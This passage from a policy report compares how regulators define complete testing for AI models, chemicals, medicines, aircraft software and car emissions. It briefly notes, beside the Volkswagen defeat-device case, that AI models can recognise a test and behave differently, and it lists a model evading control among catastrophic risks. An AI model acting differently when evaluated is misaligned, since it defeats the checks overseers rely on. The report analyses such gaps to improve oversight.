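The 31 risks mostly concern what a model writes, so they barely overlap with the four European risks, which mostly concern what somebody could do with a model or what a model could do by itself. The 2024 version tells providers to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it requires no test questions about them. The main requirements of the 2025 version omit that warning. A company could therefore meet every quota without testing whether its model can help someone attack a power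 grid.

### What 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 establish

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, and 900 of its answers are acceptable. Because the testers have tried half the bank, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of acceptable answers across the whole bank is fairly narrow, from about 88.7 to 91.3 per cent, assuming one answer per question and correct scoring.

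If the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the interval widens to about 88 to 92 per cent, and the model would need about 916 acceptable answers for the testers to be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is at least 90 per cent. A model with a true rate of 89 per cent would still pass a single sample about 17 per cent of the time, but one with a rate of 88 per cent would pass only about 3 per cent. The test is therefore quite good at catching models that often give unacceptable answers to this kind of question.

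The pass mark allows 100 failures in 1,000 questions, so passing provides very little evidence about rare failures. A test of the same length with no failures would put an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. The pass mark also weights all failures equally, so a sentence inciting terrorism counts the same as one insulting a singer.

An average can also hide a complete failure on some of the risks. Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer to every question about violating other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health, and acceptable answers to everything else. If the bank has 2,000 questions and only the minimum of 140 (7 per cent) cover these seven types of risk, the model would fail about 70 questions in a sample of 1,000 and would almost certainly pass the test.

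The stricter refusal test has the same weakness. Suppose the bank has 500 questions that the model should refuse, including 20 about incitement to separatism. The model answers all 20 and refuses the rest. A sample of 300 contains 12 of the 20 on average, and the test allows up to 15 answers, so the model would pass about 95 per cent of the time. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this, but testers would need more questions. With only 20 questions on a risk, even a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

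The result also depends on who wrote the questions. A developer that builds its own bank can fill the 870 free places with easy questions. The measures a developer may adopt under the 2025 version include using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If the same questions also decide whether the model passes, the score will be a poor guide to how it handles new ones. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

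### Who checks the Chinese tests

Under the 2024 version, the provider can assess its service itself or hire an outside agency. The company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety assessment and for its legality must sign an in-house report, though one person may sign in two of these roles. The signatures show who is accountable for a false report, but the assessment is still not independent.

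For each provision, the assessor records "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". A finding of conformity needs supporting material. If the service does not conform, the provider explains why and can offer either evidence that another measure achieves the same effect or a plan for meeting the requirement later. If even one mandatory provision is unmet, the overall conclusion is "partially met". TC260 doesn't specify whether the authorities must then reject the filing.

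Some of the quotas are also not binding. In the 2024 version, the 2,000-question total and the minimum of 50 or 20 questions per type are recommended provisions, which the assessor must ignore when reaching the overall conclusion. Coverage of all 31 types, the sample of 1,000 and the pass rate are mandatory. A bank of 1,500 questions that covered every type could therefore still lead to the conclusion "fully met".

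In the 2025 version, the 90 per cent pass rate is in the main text, while the list of risks, the question bank and the sample sizes are in appendices marked "for reference". The "T" in "GB/T" also marks a recommended national standard. A shortage of questions about age discrimination would be easy to find, but it would not necessarily break a binding rule. CSET is unsure how closely Chinese companies will follow these standards while rushing to develop new models.

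### California's duty to keep promises

California's approach grew out of a failed attempt at stronger regulation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, and commissioned a report on how to regulate them. In September 2025 the state adopted a narrower law, which the California Assembly described in a committee analysis as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

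The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but its main testing provisions cover only those with annual revenue, including affiliates, above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The list does not include manipulation of public opinion, one of the four European risks.

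A large developer must write and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, assesses models against them and uses outside evaluators. It must also "comply with" the framework. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, number of trials or level of elicitation, and doesn't forbid the release of a model that fails a test. A developer that omits a test therefore breaches the law if it committed to that test in its framework, but usually not otherwise.

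This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company whose framework commits it to 20 days of outside testing for biological weapons would be in breach if it allowed only four, but an authority would find a breach much harder to prove if the framework promised outside testing "where appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found such phrases in most company policies before the law existed. The duty to publish limits the problem, because customers, journalists and competitors can see a vague promise and criticise it.

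A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't require publication before the next release, so a company could drop a planned test, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. It would still have to avoid misleading statements in the meantime.

A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may remove information to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can learn from a summary whether outsiders tested the model, but they are less likely to learn how long the testers spent on prompting, because the law doesn't require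 that detail.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that claims to have tested a model for hacking when it hasn't could therefore break the law even if its framework never promised the test. Failing to mention a missing test is harder to judge, but it could be misleading if the rest of the report implied that testing was complete.

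California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million, a maximum that late amendments reduced from $10 million, according to the California Legislature. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, one maximum penalty would be 0.2 per cent of that revenue, while the European maximum would be €15 million. A good test can cost about as much as the Californian maximum, or more. The 20 unpublished vulnerabilities for EquiStamp's proposed hacking benchmark would alone have cost $1 million to $2 million.

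The law has no regular outside check on whether developers follow their frameworks. An earlier version would have required annual third-party audits, starting only in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly. The enacted law requires developers only to describe their approach to outside assessment and disclose how much they used it. Employees who report a violation have legal protection, which matters because they may be the only people who know the company skipped a test.

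### Other American rules

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy, since a detailed rule could soon be out of date and waiting to regulate could leave the public exposed. This is a reasonable defence of a law without quotas, but it is weaker if companies can decide how much evidence to produce. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

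California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Insofar as these laws also hold a developer to its own plan, omitting a test would be a breach only if the plan included that test. A state could close that gap by requiring specific tests or by prohibiting release without adequate evidence of safety.

At the federal level, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026 on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit, so a court couldn't penalize a company under the accord for omitting a test. However, a signatory that falsely claimed to have audited catastrophic risk could break California's rule against misleading statements.

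### The same gap in three places

Whether a missing test is a breach can depend more on where the developer releases the model than on how dangerous the gap is. The table applies the three main designs of testing duties to four gaps.

| Missing evidence | European code | Chinese standards | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test of hacking ability | Departs from the code, because cyberattacks are a compulsory risk | No named risk type requires it | Breach if the framework promised the test |
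| No questions about age discrimination | Departs from the code only if the provider identified this as a systemic risk | Falls short of the required coverage in 2024 and the reference method in 2025 | No breach, because this is not a catastrophic risk |
| Tests in English only, though the model also supports Hindi | Depends on the risk scenarios and expected use | Falls short of the 2025 reference method | Breach if the framework promised tests in Hindi |
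| No outside evaluator | Allowed for similarly safe models or after a failed search | Allowed | Allowed unless the framework promised one, but the developer must disclose it |

Checking the tests also takes different skills under each set of rules. Counting Chinese test questions is a completeness check that an official can do without knowing much about AI. Comparing a Californian developer's records with its published plan is also a completeness check, but against a list that the developer wrote. The AI Office needs specialists to decide whether European tests were state of the art, because this is an adequacy check, a judgment of whether the evidence is good enough to support the provider's claim.

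A developer that releases one model in all three places can reuse only part of its evidence. Its European hacking tests can't replace the 50 questions about age discrimination in its Chinese question bank, and that bank doesn't measure how well the model attacks computer networks.

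## Required data and completeness checks for chemicals and medicines

Chemical and drug companies have much less choice than a Californian AI developer about what to test. Regulators specify most of the tests in advance, and a company that omits one needs an accepted reason. In the European Union, a chemical company can start selling once its file is complete, and officials may not examine the contents until years later, whereas in the United States a complete file only allows the review of a drug to begin.

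### One solvent under the European rules

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The tests they need depend mainly on the tonnage. Each row of the table adds to the requirements in the rows above it.

| Tonnes a year | Annex | Examples of the tests it adds |
|---|---|---|
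| 1 or more | VII | Skin and eye irritation, mutations in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas |
| 10 or more | VIII | 28-day toxicity study, screening for effects on reproduction, short-term harm to fish |
| 100 or more | IX | 90-day toxicity study, harm to unborn offspring in one species, long-term harm to aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | X | Harm to unborn offspring in a second species, extended study of reproduction |

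Tonnage roughly indicates how many people and rivers a substance will reach, but not how toxic it is. A company can therefore sell five tonnes of something quite toxic after fairly little testing. The advantage of tonnage is that an inspector can check it from the company's books. California's threshold for AI models, which is based on computing operations, has much the same strength and weakness.

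Suppose a company makes 150 tonnes of a new solvent a year and hasn't done the required 90-day study, in which laboratory animals receive the solvent every day. It can file a testing proposal instead. To prevent needless animal experiments, the law requires a company to get ECHA's approval before it starts the tests in Annexes IX and X, but the company can sell the substance in the meantime. A complete file can therefore contain a plan for a test in place of a result, which makes the missing test a declared gap. ECHA examined 108 such proposals in 2025, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

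Annex XI gives the company several ways to avoid the study. The company can combine weaker pieces of evidence, use a computer model that predicts toxicity from chemical structure, or show that people will hardly come into contact with the solvent. It can also infer the result from a study of a similar substance, which toxicologists call read-across. Makers of medical devices can sometimes rely on an equivalent device in the same way. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it inferred from Claude Mythos 5.1 that Claude Opus 5.5 could not help create novel weapons.

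Read-across can miss serious harms. Hexane and pentane are similar solvents, but only hexane damages nerves, because the body turns it into a toxic compound. Inferring hexane's safety from a study of pentane would have missed this. Annex XI therefore requires the company to document why the comparison is justified. *ECHA compliance checks on REACH dossiers* presents cases in which ECHA rejected companies' substitutes for tests, and notes that compliance may be harder for substances with several constituents or a variable composition.

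Suppose the solvent company finds a 90-day study of a closely related chemical, writes two pages explaining why the result should also apply to its solvent, and then submits its file.

### Checking that the data are there

Under Article 20 of REACH, reproduced in *Common provisions for all registrations* (2020), ECHA has three weeks to confirm that the company has supplied every required element and paid the fee. The check "shall not include an assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data or of any justification. If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline for supplying it and rejects the registration if the company misses that deadline. If the company hears nothing to the contrary within the three weeks, it can start selling.

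ECHA's software once checked only that the relevant fields contained text, even if it was meaningless. Companies could run the same software on their files before submitting them. For both new registrations and updates, ECHA staff now also check parts of each file that software cannot. But according to ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024), staff still check only that the required data are present.

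The solvent therefore passes the completeness check, because the field for the 90-day study contains a justification and nobody at this stage may reject the file over a weak one. Someone inspecting a calculator under the same instructions would confirm that the folder contains a report on division, even if the engineer had tested only 4 ÷ 2.

### Checking that the data are good enough

Article 41 of REACH lets ECHA check whether any registration meets the requirements. ECHA originally had to check at least 5 per cent of the registrations in each tonnage band. The European Commission (2019) proposed checking more after finding that the information in about a third of the checked registrations did not meet the requirements. The minimum is now 20 per cent, to be met by the end of 2023 for substances at 100 tonnes or more and by the end of 2027 for the rest.

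If ECHA picks the solvent and rejects the comparison with its relative, it drafts a decision requiring the 90-day study. The company can comment, and the EU's member states can propose changes. The final decision sets a deadline for the data. The company is allowed to sell the solvent throughout, so people could use it for years before ECHA judges whether the comparison is sound.

ECHA's latest figures suggest that this is a common problem. *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group, reports that the agency evaluated over 10,000 files from 2021 to 2025. It found substantial non-compliance in many files and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information.

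Companies that sell the same substance normally share their main data in a joint submission, so one decision can concern many files. In 2025, for example, ECHA's 214 checks covered nearly 1,200 files but only 196 substances. Dividing 1,198 by 10,000 (about 12 per cent) therefore does not give the share of files that fell short.

In 2018 ECHA checked 286 registrations and asked for more information in 211 of them, or 74 per cent, according to the Food Packaging Forum. That is more than twice the Commission's later figure of about a third, though the two may count different things. Kennedys' *ECHA guidance on rectifying information gaps in dossiers* points out that ECHA generally opens checks on files that already look incomplete, so neither figure estimates the failure rate for all registrations. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of files.

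Britain has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* lists 13 completed checks, six of which led to demands for more data. Even if the 13 files were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 19 to 75 per cent.

These figures leave the typical failure rate uncertain, but they show that a file accepted as complete can still be inadequate. ECHA had accepted the registrations as complete before it found the missing information. The clearest examples come from companies that had left a joint submission and filed separately. ECHA checked 13 of their files in 2025 and found almost all non-compliant.

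Most companies supply the data once ECHA demands them. BfR's *ECHA's results on data quality in REACH*, a set of slides on the first ten years of checks, reports that 1,235 of 1,442 concluded evaluations (86 per cent) ended with compliant information. The recent record looks worse. In the cases ECHA followed up in 2025, which covered 241 substances, about 70 per cent of companies had submitted what it asked for, and ECHA referred the rest to national authorities for enforcement. JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* gives the same count of 241 substances for 2024, so that count may belong to 2024 rather than 2025.

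After receiving the missing data, ECHA referred more than 15 per cent of cases to national authorities and recommended that they consider further measures against the risk. The substances in those cases had been on sale while the data were missing.

ECHA cannot take a substance off the market when its file fails the check. Only national authorities can enforce the law against a company that doesn't provide the data, according to an agency statement reposted by Chemycal. In April 2026 the Commission abandoned a long-planned revision of REACH. It no longer appears to be considering changes to the registration procedure, though it could still require more data for low tonnages, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

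### How many patients are enough

Drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed in the 1990s on how many people should take a new drug before approval. Their guideline, ICH E1, covers drugs that patients take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. EMA's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets the total at about 1,500 people, including those who take the drug only briefly. Usually 300 to 600 of them should take it for six months, and 100 for at least a year.

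The six-month group is larger because most side effects first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months. The one-year group is meant to reveal reactions that develop late. If none of those 100 patients has a serious reaction, the 3/*n* bound gives a rate of no more than 3 per cent a year, the same figure as in the guideline.

The table shows each group's chance of including at least one patient who has a reaction, at three true reaction rates. These figures apply if patients take the drug long enough for the reaction to appear.

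| Patients | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one year) | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 600 (six months) | 99.8% | 45% | 6% |
| 1,500 (any length) | over 99.9% | 78% | 14% |

A single case also doesn't show that the drug caused it. If one patient in 1,500 has a heart attack, doctors need to know how many would have had one without the drug. A placebo group lets them compare the two rates, but many of the longer studies don't have one.

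Regulators did not expect trials to characterise reactions that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, and left those to monitoring after approval. A drug that kills one patient in 10,000 would have an 86 per cent chance of causing no deaths in a 1,500-patient programme. If a million people then took it, about 100 would die. Regulators accept this risk because ruling it out would take a trial of about 30,000 patients, and other patients would have to wait for the drug.

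The regulators acknowledged that the one-year figure was largely a judgement, based on the chance of detecting a given rate and on what was practical. Their requirements also differed. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients in total because it required companies to monitor their drugs after approval. The United States and Japan wanted the one-year data before approval, while Europe allowed companies to submit them afterwards.

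The numbers are also only a starting point. A company needs more patients, or longer trials, if animal studies or related drugs suggest that harm could develop late. It may need more patients if the benefit is small or reaches only a few of the people who take the drug, as with some preventive treatments for healthy people. It may need fewer if the disease is rare.

### The American filing review

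The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 60 days to decide whether to "file" an application for a new drug, meaning accept it for review. eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* requires the application to be "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review". The FDA may refuse to file an application that lacks a completed form or an English translation, or that visibly omits any information the law requires.

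For each laboratory or animal study of the drug's safety, the company must state that the study followed the FDA's laboratory rules or briefly explain why it did not. A study that broke those rules doesn't make the application incomplete if the company admits it, although reviewers may later give the study little weight.

The FDA does refuse incomplete applications. *FDA Cracks Down on Incomplete Applications*, in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that the agency turned away Celgene's application for ozanimod, a promising drug for multiple sclerosis. The FDA approved ozanimod in 2020, so the refusal delayed a drug that eventually met the standard. A company that disagrees with a refusal can ask for a meeting and then insist on a review, but the FDA must then review the application with the same gaps.

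During these 60 days, FDA staff may also notice weaknesses in the evidence itself. Under an internal FDA procedure, these are "filing review issues", which are separate from the grounds for refusing to file. The staff examine them in the main review. The FDA approves a drug only after deciding that it meets the legal standards for safety and effectiveness, and the rules allow the agency to use its scientific judgement to determine how much evidence a particular drug needs.

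The FDA therefore judges whether every new drug application is adequate before sale, while ECHA judges only some registrations, after sale. The difference is partly due to workload. ECHA received 18,911 new registrations and 45,189 updates in five years, or almost 13,000 submissions a year. The FDA approves only about 50 entirely new drugs in a typical year.

### Approval before the trials are finished

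Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease on less evidence than usual. The company can rely on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as tumour shrinkage, but must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. Tumour shrinkage resembles a proxy task in an AI evaluation and can mislead in a similar way, since a drug may shrink tumours without prolonging anyone's life.

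Many companies have been slow to finish confirmatory trials. RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway* summarises a review by the US health department's inspector general of 278 accelerated approvals. Companies had completed the confirmatory trials for 139 of them, taking 48 months on average. A quarter of the approvals dated from 2020 and 2021, and many of their trials were not yet due, so the 50 per cent completion rate overstates the delay. Some trials, however, were between five and 12 years late. Companies had withdrawn 35 applications, 18 of them since January 2021.

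A second study avoids that problem by comparing each trial with its own deadline. Of 177 confirmatory trials for approvals between 2012 and 2021, 54 per cent missed their deadlines, according to RAPS. Twenty-four of the late trials finished a median of 1.8 years after their deadlines.

A company has little reason to hurry a confirmatory trial once its drug is on sale, since the trial could lead to the drug's withdrawal. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial that could assign them to a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Both problems are smaller if the trial begins before approval, but until the end of 2022 the FDA could not require that. If a drug met all the other criteria and the trial had not started, "we couldn't say no", an FDA official said in RAPS's *FDA and industry support fixes to accelerated approval*.

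Congress changed this in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* explains that the FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before approval, or within a set time afterwards. The agency must also publish the status of these trials every six months instead of every year, and it has a quicker procedure for withdrawing approvals. *When is a Confirmatory Trial “Underway” or Conducted with “Due Diligence” Enough* (Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine, 2025) discusses the draft guidance the agency published in January 2025 on when a trial counts as underway.

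The first results were encouraging. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect* (2024) reports that of 11 new products that received accelerated approval in 2023, ten had confirmatory trials underway or completed when they were approved. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. But the sample is small, and trials that have started can still finish late.

Confirmatory trials can also reveal harm. The FDA gave the cancer drug Tazverik accelerated approval in 2020. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that tracks such approvals, reports that the drug's two approved uses were withdrawn in June 2026 after a safety problem appeared in its confirmatory trial.

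### From drugs and solvents to AI models

The division between completeness and adequacy checks is easy to apply to AI models. ECHA's experience suggests that the adequacy check should come before release if the harm could be serious. But under the European code of practice, the AI Office may receive a developer's report only when the model goes on sale, or even later, so its position is closer to ECHA's than to the FDA's. The AI Office has two advantages over ECHA, which are that the Commission can itself restrict a model and that, with perhaps 5 to 15 companies under the strictest rules, officials could realistically examine every report.

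A duty to finish missing tests after release is harder to apply to AI. Confirmatory drug trials took four years on average, whereas Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 two months after Claude Mythos Preview. A developer with four years to finish a test might deliver the result long after everyone had stopped using the model. Requiring the test to be underway at release and due within weeks would suit AI better.

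The lists themselves are much harder to copy for AI. Toxicologists know from decades of injuries that a chemical may irritate skin, cause mutations or harm unborn children, and they have a standard test for each. ICH E1 could likewise draw on past experience of when side effects appear. AI developers have no comparable record, so a complete file for an AI model would be more likely to miss harms that aren't on the list.

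Test results for a chemical also stay valid longer than those for an AI model. A solvent's molecules do not change, so a sound 90-day study can be used for decades, whereas an AI model and the tools around it can change within weeks.

Testing a model on 1,500 prompts is not equivalent to testing a drug on 1,500 patients. Patients in a trial are roughly like those who will take the drug later, and neither group is trying to cause a side effect, whereas people looking for a jailbreak are trying to get a dangerous answer. Drug regulators can leave rare reactions to later monitoring partly because each reaction harms one patient and the reports can protect others. A single dangerous answer from an AI model could harm thousands of people before anyone reported it.

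## Fixed test criteria for aircraft software and vehicle emissions

Regulators of aircraft software and car exhaust also decide in advance what counts as complete testing. For aircraft software, the company has to show its tests ran enough of the program's code. For many years, car makers only had to keep exhaust below a limit during a standard laboratory drive. Both rules let an inspector give a clear yes or no, but a product can satisfy either rule and still fail in conditions the rule doesn't cover.

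### Severity and code coverage

Under DO-178C, the standard that companies normally follow to get aircraft software approved, a company works out the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft. The software's assurance level depends on that effect and determines the required code coverage, meaning how thoroughly the tests must exercise the program's code. The standard sets no failure rate for testers to measure, because testing can't demonstrate the very low rates that aircraft software needs.

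| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, every decision, and each condition's own effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No code coverage requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | No code coverage requirement |

LDRA's *DO-178C structural coverage analysis* explains that tests cover a statement (a single instruction) by running it at least once, and a decision (a point where the program chooses between paths, such as an "if") by making it come out both true and false. When a decision depends on several conditions, tests at Level A must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

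Verifysoft's *DO-178B Certifications for avionics software with Testwell CTC++ Test Coverage Analyzer* describes the standard's previous edition, which required someone independent to confirm decision coverage at the top two levels, A and B. At Level A, engineers also had to analyse the machine code, because the compiler that translates a program can add instructions the programmer never wrote.

### An example with three conditions

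Suppose a program opens an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help the aircraft brake after landing. The program should open them only if the pilot has pulled a lever and at least one of two sensors detects a wheel on the ground. These three conditions have eight possible combinations.

| Combination | Lever pulled | Left wheel down | Right wheel down | Reversers should open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
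| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

If the program is one "if" statement containing one instruction, combination 1 alone runs every statement, which is enough for Level C. Adding combination 8 tests the decision as both true and false, as Level B requires. For Level A, the engineer can use combinations 2, 3, 4 and 6. Combinations 2 and 6 differ only in the lever and have different correct outcomes. In the same way, 2 and 4 isolate the left wheel, and 3 and 4 isolate the right.

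Four tests therefore replace eight. The reduction grows quickly with the number of conditions, because a decision with *n* separate conditions typically needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC but has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. With 20 conditions, the minimum is typically 21 tests, compared with 1,048,576 to cover every combination.

The extra tests at Level A can catch mistakes. If the programmer wrote "both wheels" instead of "at least one wheel", combinations 1 and 8 would still give the right results, but combination 2 would expose the error. However, if the programmer wrote "exactly one wheel", all four Level A tests would pass and code coverage would be complete, even though the reversers would stay shut whenever both wheels were on the ground, as they are after almost every landing.

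### Requirements before coverage

An engineer who started from the requirement would have tested an ordinary landing and found that mistake. Under DO-178C, engineers therefore write their tests from the requirements and measure code coverage afterwards. The measurement either shows that the tests are adequate or helps engineers refine them, according to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015).

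If the tests leave some lines of code unexecuted, the engineers may have forgotten a test, the lines may do something that no requirement mentions, or the program may be unable to reach them. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, notes that all source code must trace back to a requirement and that engineers must show they have removed dead code.

Requirements-based tests and code coverage reports can't reveal a case that is missing from both the requirements and the code. If nobody considered a runway so wet that the wheels slide without triggering the sensors, the program has no code for that case, so the coverage report shows no gap. On Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, part of the problem was a design that let software act on a single sensor's reading.

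Code coverage can also miss errors in a function that the requirements do mention. Suppose the calculator's multiplication program has room for only 15 digits in the answer. Tests that multiply a few small numbers could run every statement and decision, but the product of two large eight-digit numbers has 16 digits and would come out wrong. Full code coverage is therefore not a reliable criterion in Goodenough and Gerhart's sense.

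In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report a survey in which many developers considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. They attribute some of the difficulty to how little had been written about it. Their 2001 guide with colleagues, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, gives officials five steps for checking a company's claim to have achieved MC/DC without special software. No similar procedure exists for checking an AI developer's claim that its tests were complete.

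### Why neural networks have no equivalent

The code that runs a large neural network is fairly short and repeats much the same arithmetic for every input, so a single prompt can run most of it. The model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which are numbers rather than instructions. Tests could therefore cover all of the code and still give almost no information about what the model does.

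Researchers have tried counting the artificial neurons that a set of tests activates, but no such measure has gained the standing of MC/DC. One neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs, and no requirement specifies what it should do, so activating it doesn't show that it works correctly. Testing every pattern of activity is impossible, since even 1,000 neurons that could only be on or off would have about 10<sup>301</sup> patterns.

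EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, acknowledges that requirements may not describe a learning system's behaviour as fully as they describe that of conventional software. It proposes instead that companies declare the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They would also test how the system handles new data and disturbances, and monitor it in service.

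A company testing a camera system that recognises runways might list 50 runways, four kinds of weather and three kinds of light, which gives 600 combinations. Completeness then depends on the data rather than the code. Two images of the same combination can still differ in ways that matter, but the camera system has a limited job, unlike a general-purpose language model.

EASA was still developing its approach in 2026. It published proposed specifications in November 2025 and a proposed third version of its guidance in June 2026. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications are meant to prepare the industry for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA has a separate level for systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence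 consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would fit the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

### The laboratory test that Volkswagen's cars recognised

To certify a car in the United States, a technician runs it on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds, the FTP-75 cycle, while instruments analyse the exhaust. Regulators can compare the results because every car follows the same cycle, but manufacturers also know exactly what the test will be.

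Volkswagen used that knowledge to cheat. On rollers, a car's driven wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves. The notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015 listed the position of the steering wheel among the signals that the software used, along with speed, engine running time and air pressure. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emission controls fully on only when it detected a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful to health. (AI models that recognise a test can create a similar gap even if nobody programmed them to do so.)

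Thompson, Carder and colleagues found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them outside the laboratory, on five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). The first car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on hilly roads. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the first two as Volkswagens.

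On the laboratory cycle, the two Volkswagens averaged 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, well under the limit of about 0.043. Thompson and colleagues had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. Cold engines couldn't explain the higher emissions on the road, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less. The first car emitted roughly 19 to 90 per cent more NOx while cleaning its soot filter, but that is too little to explain a fifteenfold excess.

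Because they tested only three cars, Thompson and colleagues declined to generalise to other vehicles. Three were enough to show that a car could pass in the laboratory and fail badly on the road, but they could not tell why from their measurements. The third car's result on hills suggests that demanding driving can raise emissions a lot, and the second Volkswagen met the limit on flat stretches of motorway at a steady speed.

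After regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings for certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports. American law prohibits such a "defeat device", so the authorities could penalise Volkswagen for installing it without tracing anyone's illness to a particular car. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and pay another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

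### Europe's road tests

Diesel cars from many manufacturers polluted more on European roads than in the laboratory. IVL, a Swedish research institute, found that cars approved under the Euro 5 standard emitted on average about five to six times the permitted NOx. Early cars under the stricter Euro 6 standard emitted about five times their limit. In a study of several large markets, light diesel vehicles emitted an average of 2.3 times the limit, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *New study quantifies global health environmental impacts*. That study attributed about 11,400 deaths in the EU to excess emissions from all diesel vehicles.

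The European Commission had been working on a road test since 2007, well before the scandal. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass both a road test and an improved laboratory test before sale. In the road test, a driver takes the car through real traffic with portable instruments attached. These instruments are less precise than laboratory equipment, so the rules multiply the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor". *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the factors. The last column applies them to the diesel limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre.

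| Standard | Factor introduced | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road, diesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Euro 6d | 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e | 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The first factor let some cars pass even though they exceeded the laboratory limit. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German campaign group, cites a Ford Focus that emitted 119 milligrams per kilometre on the road and another diesel that emitted over 100 in all three tests. Both were within the permitted 168. A tolerance for measurement error can thus allow extra pollution, but officials could reduce it as the instruments improved.

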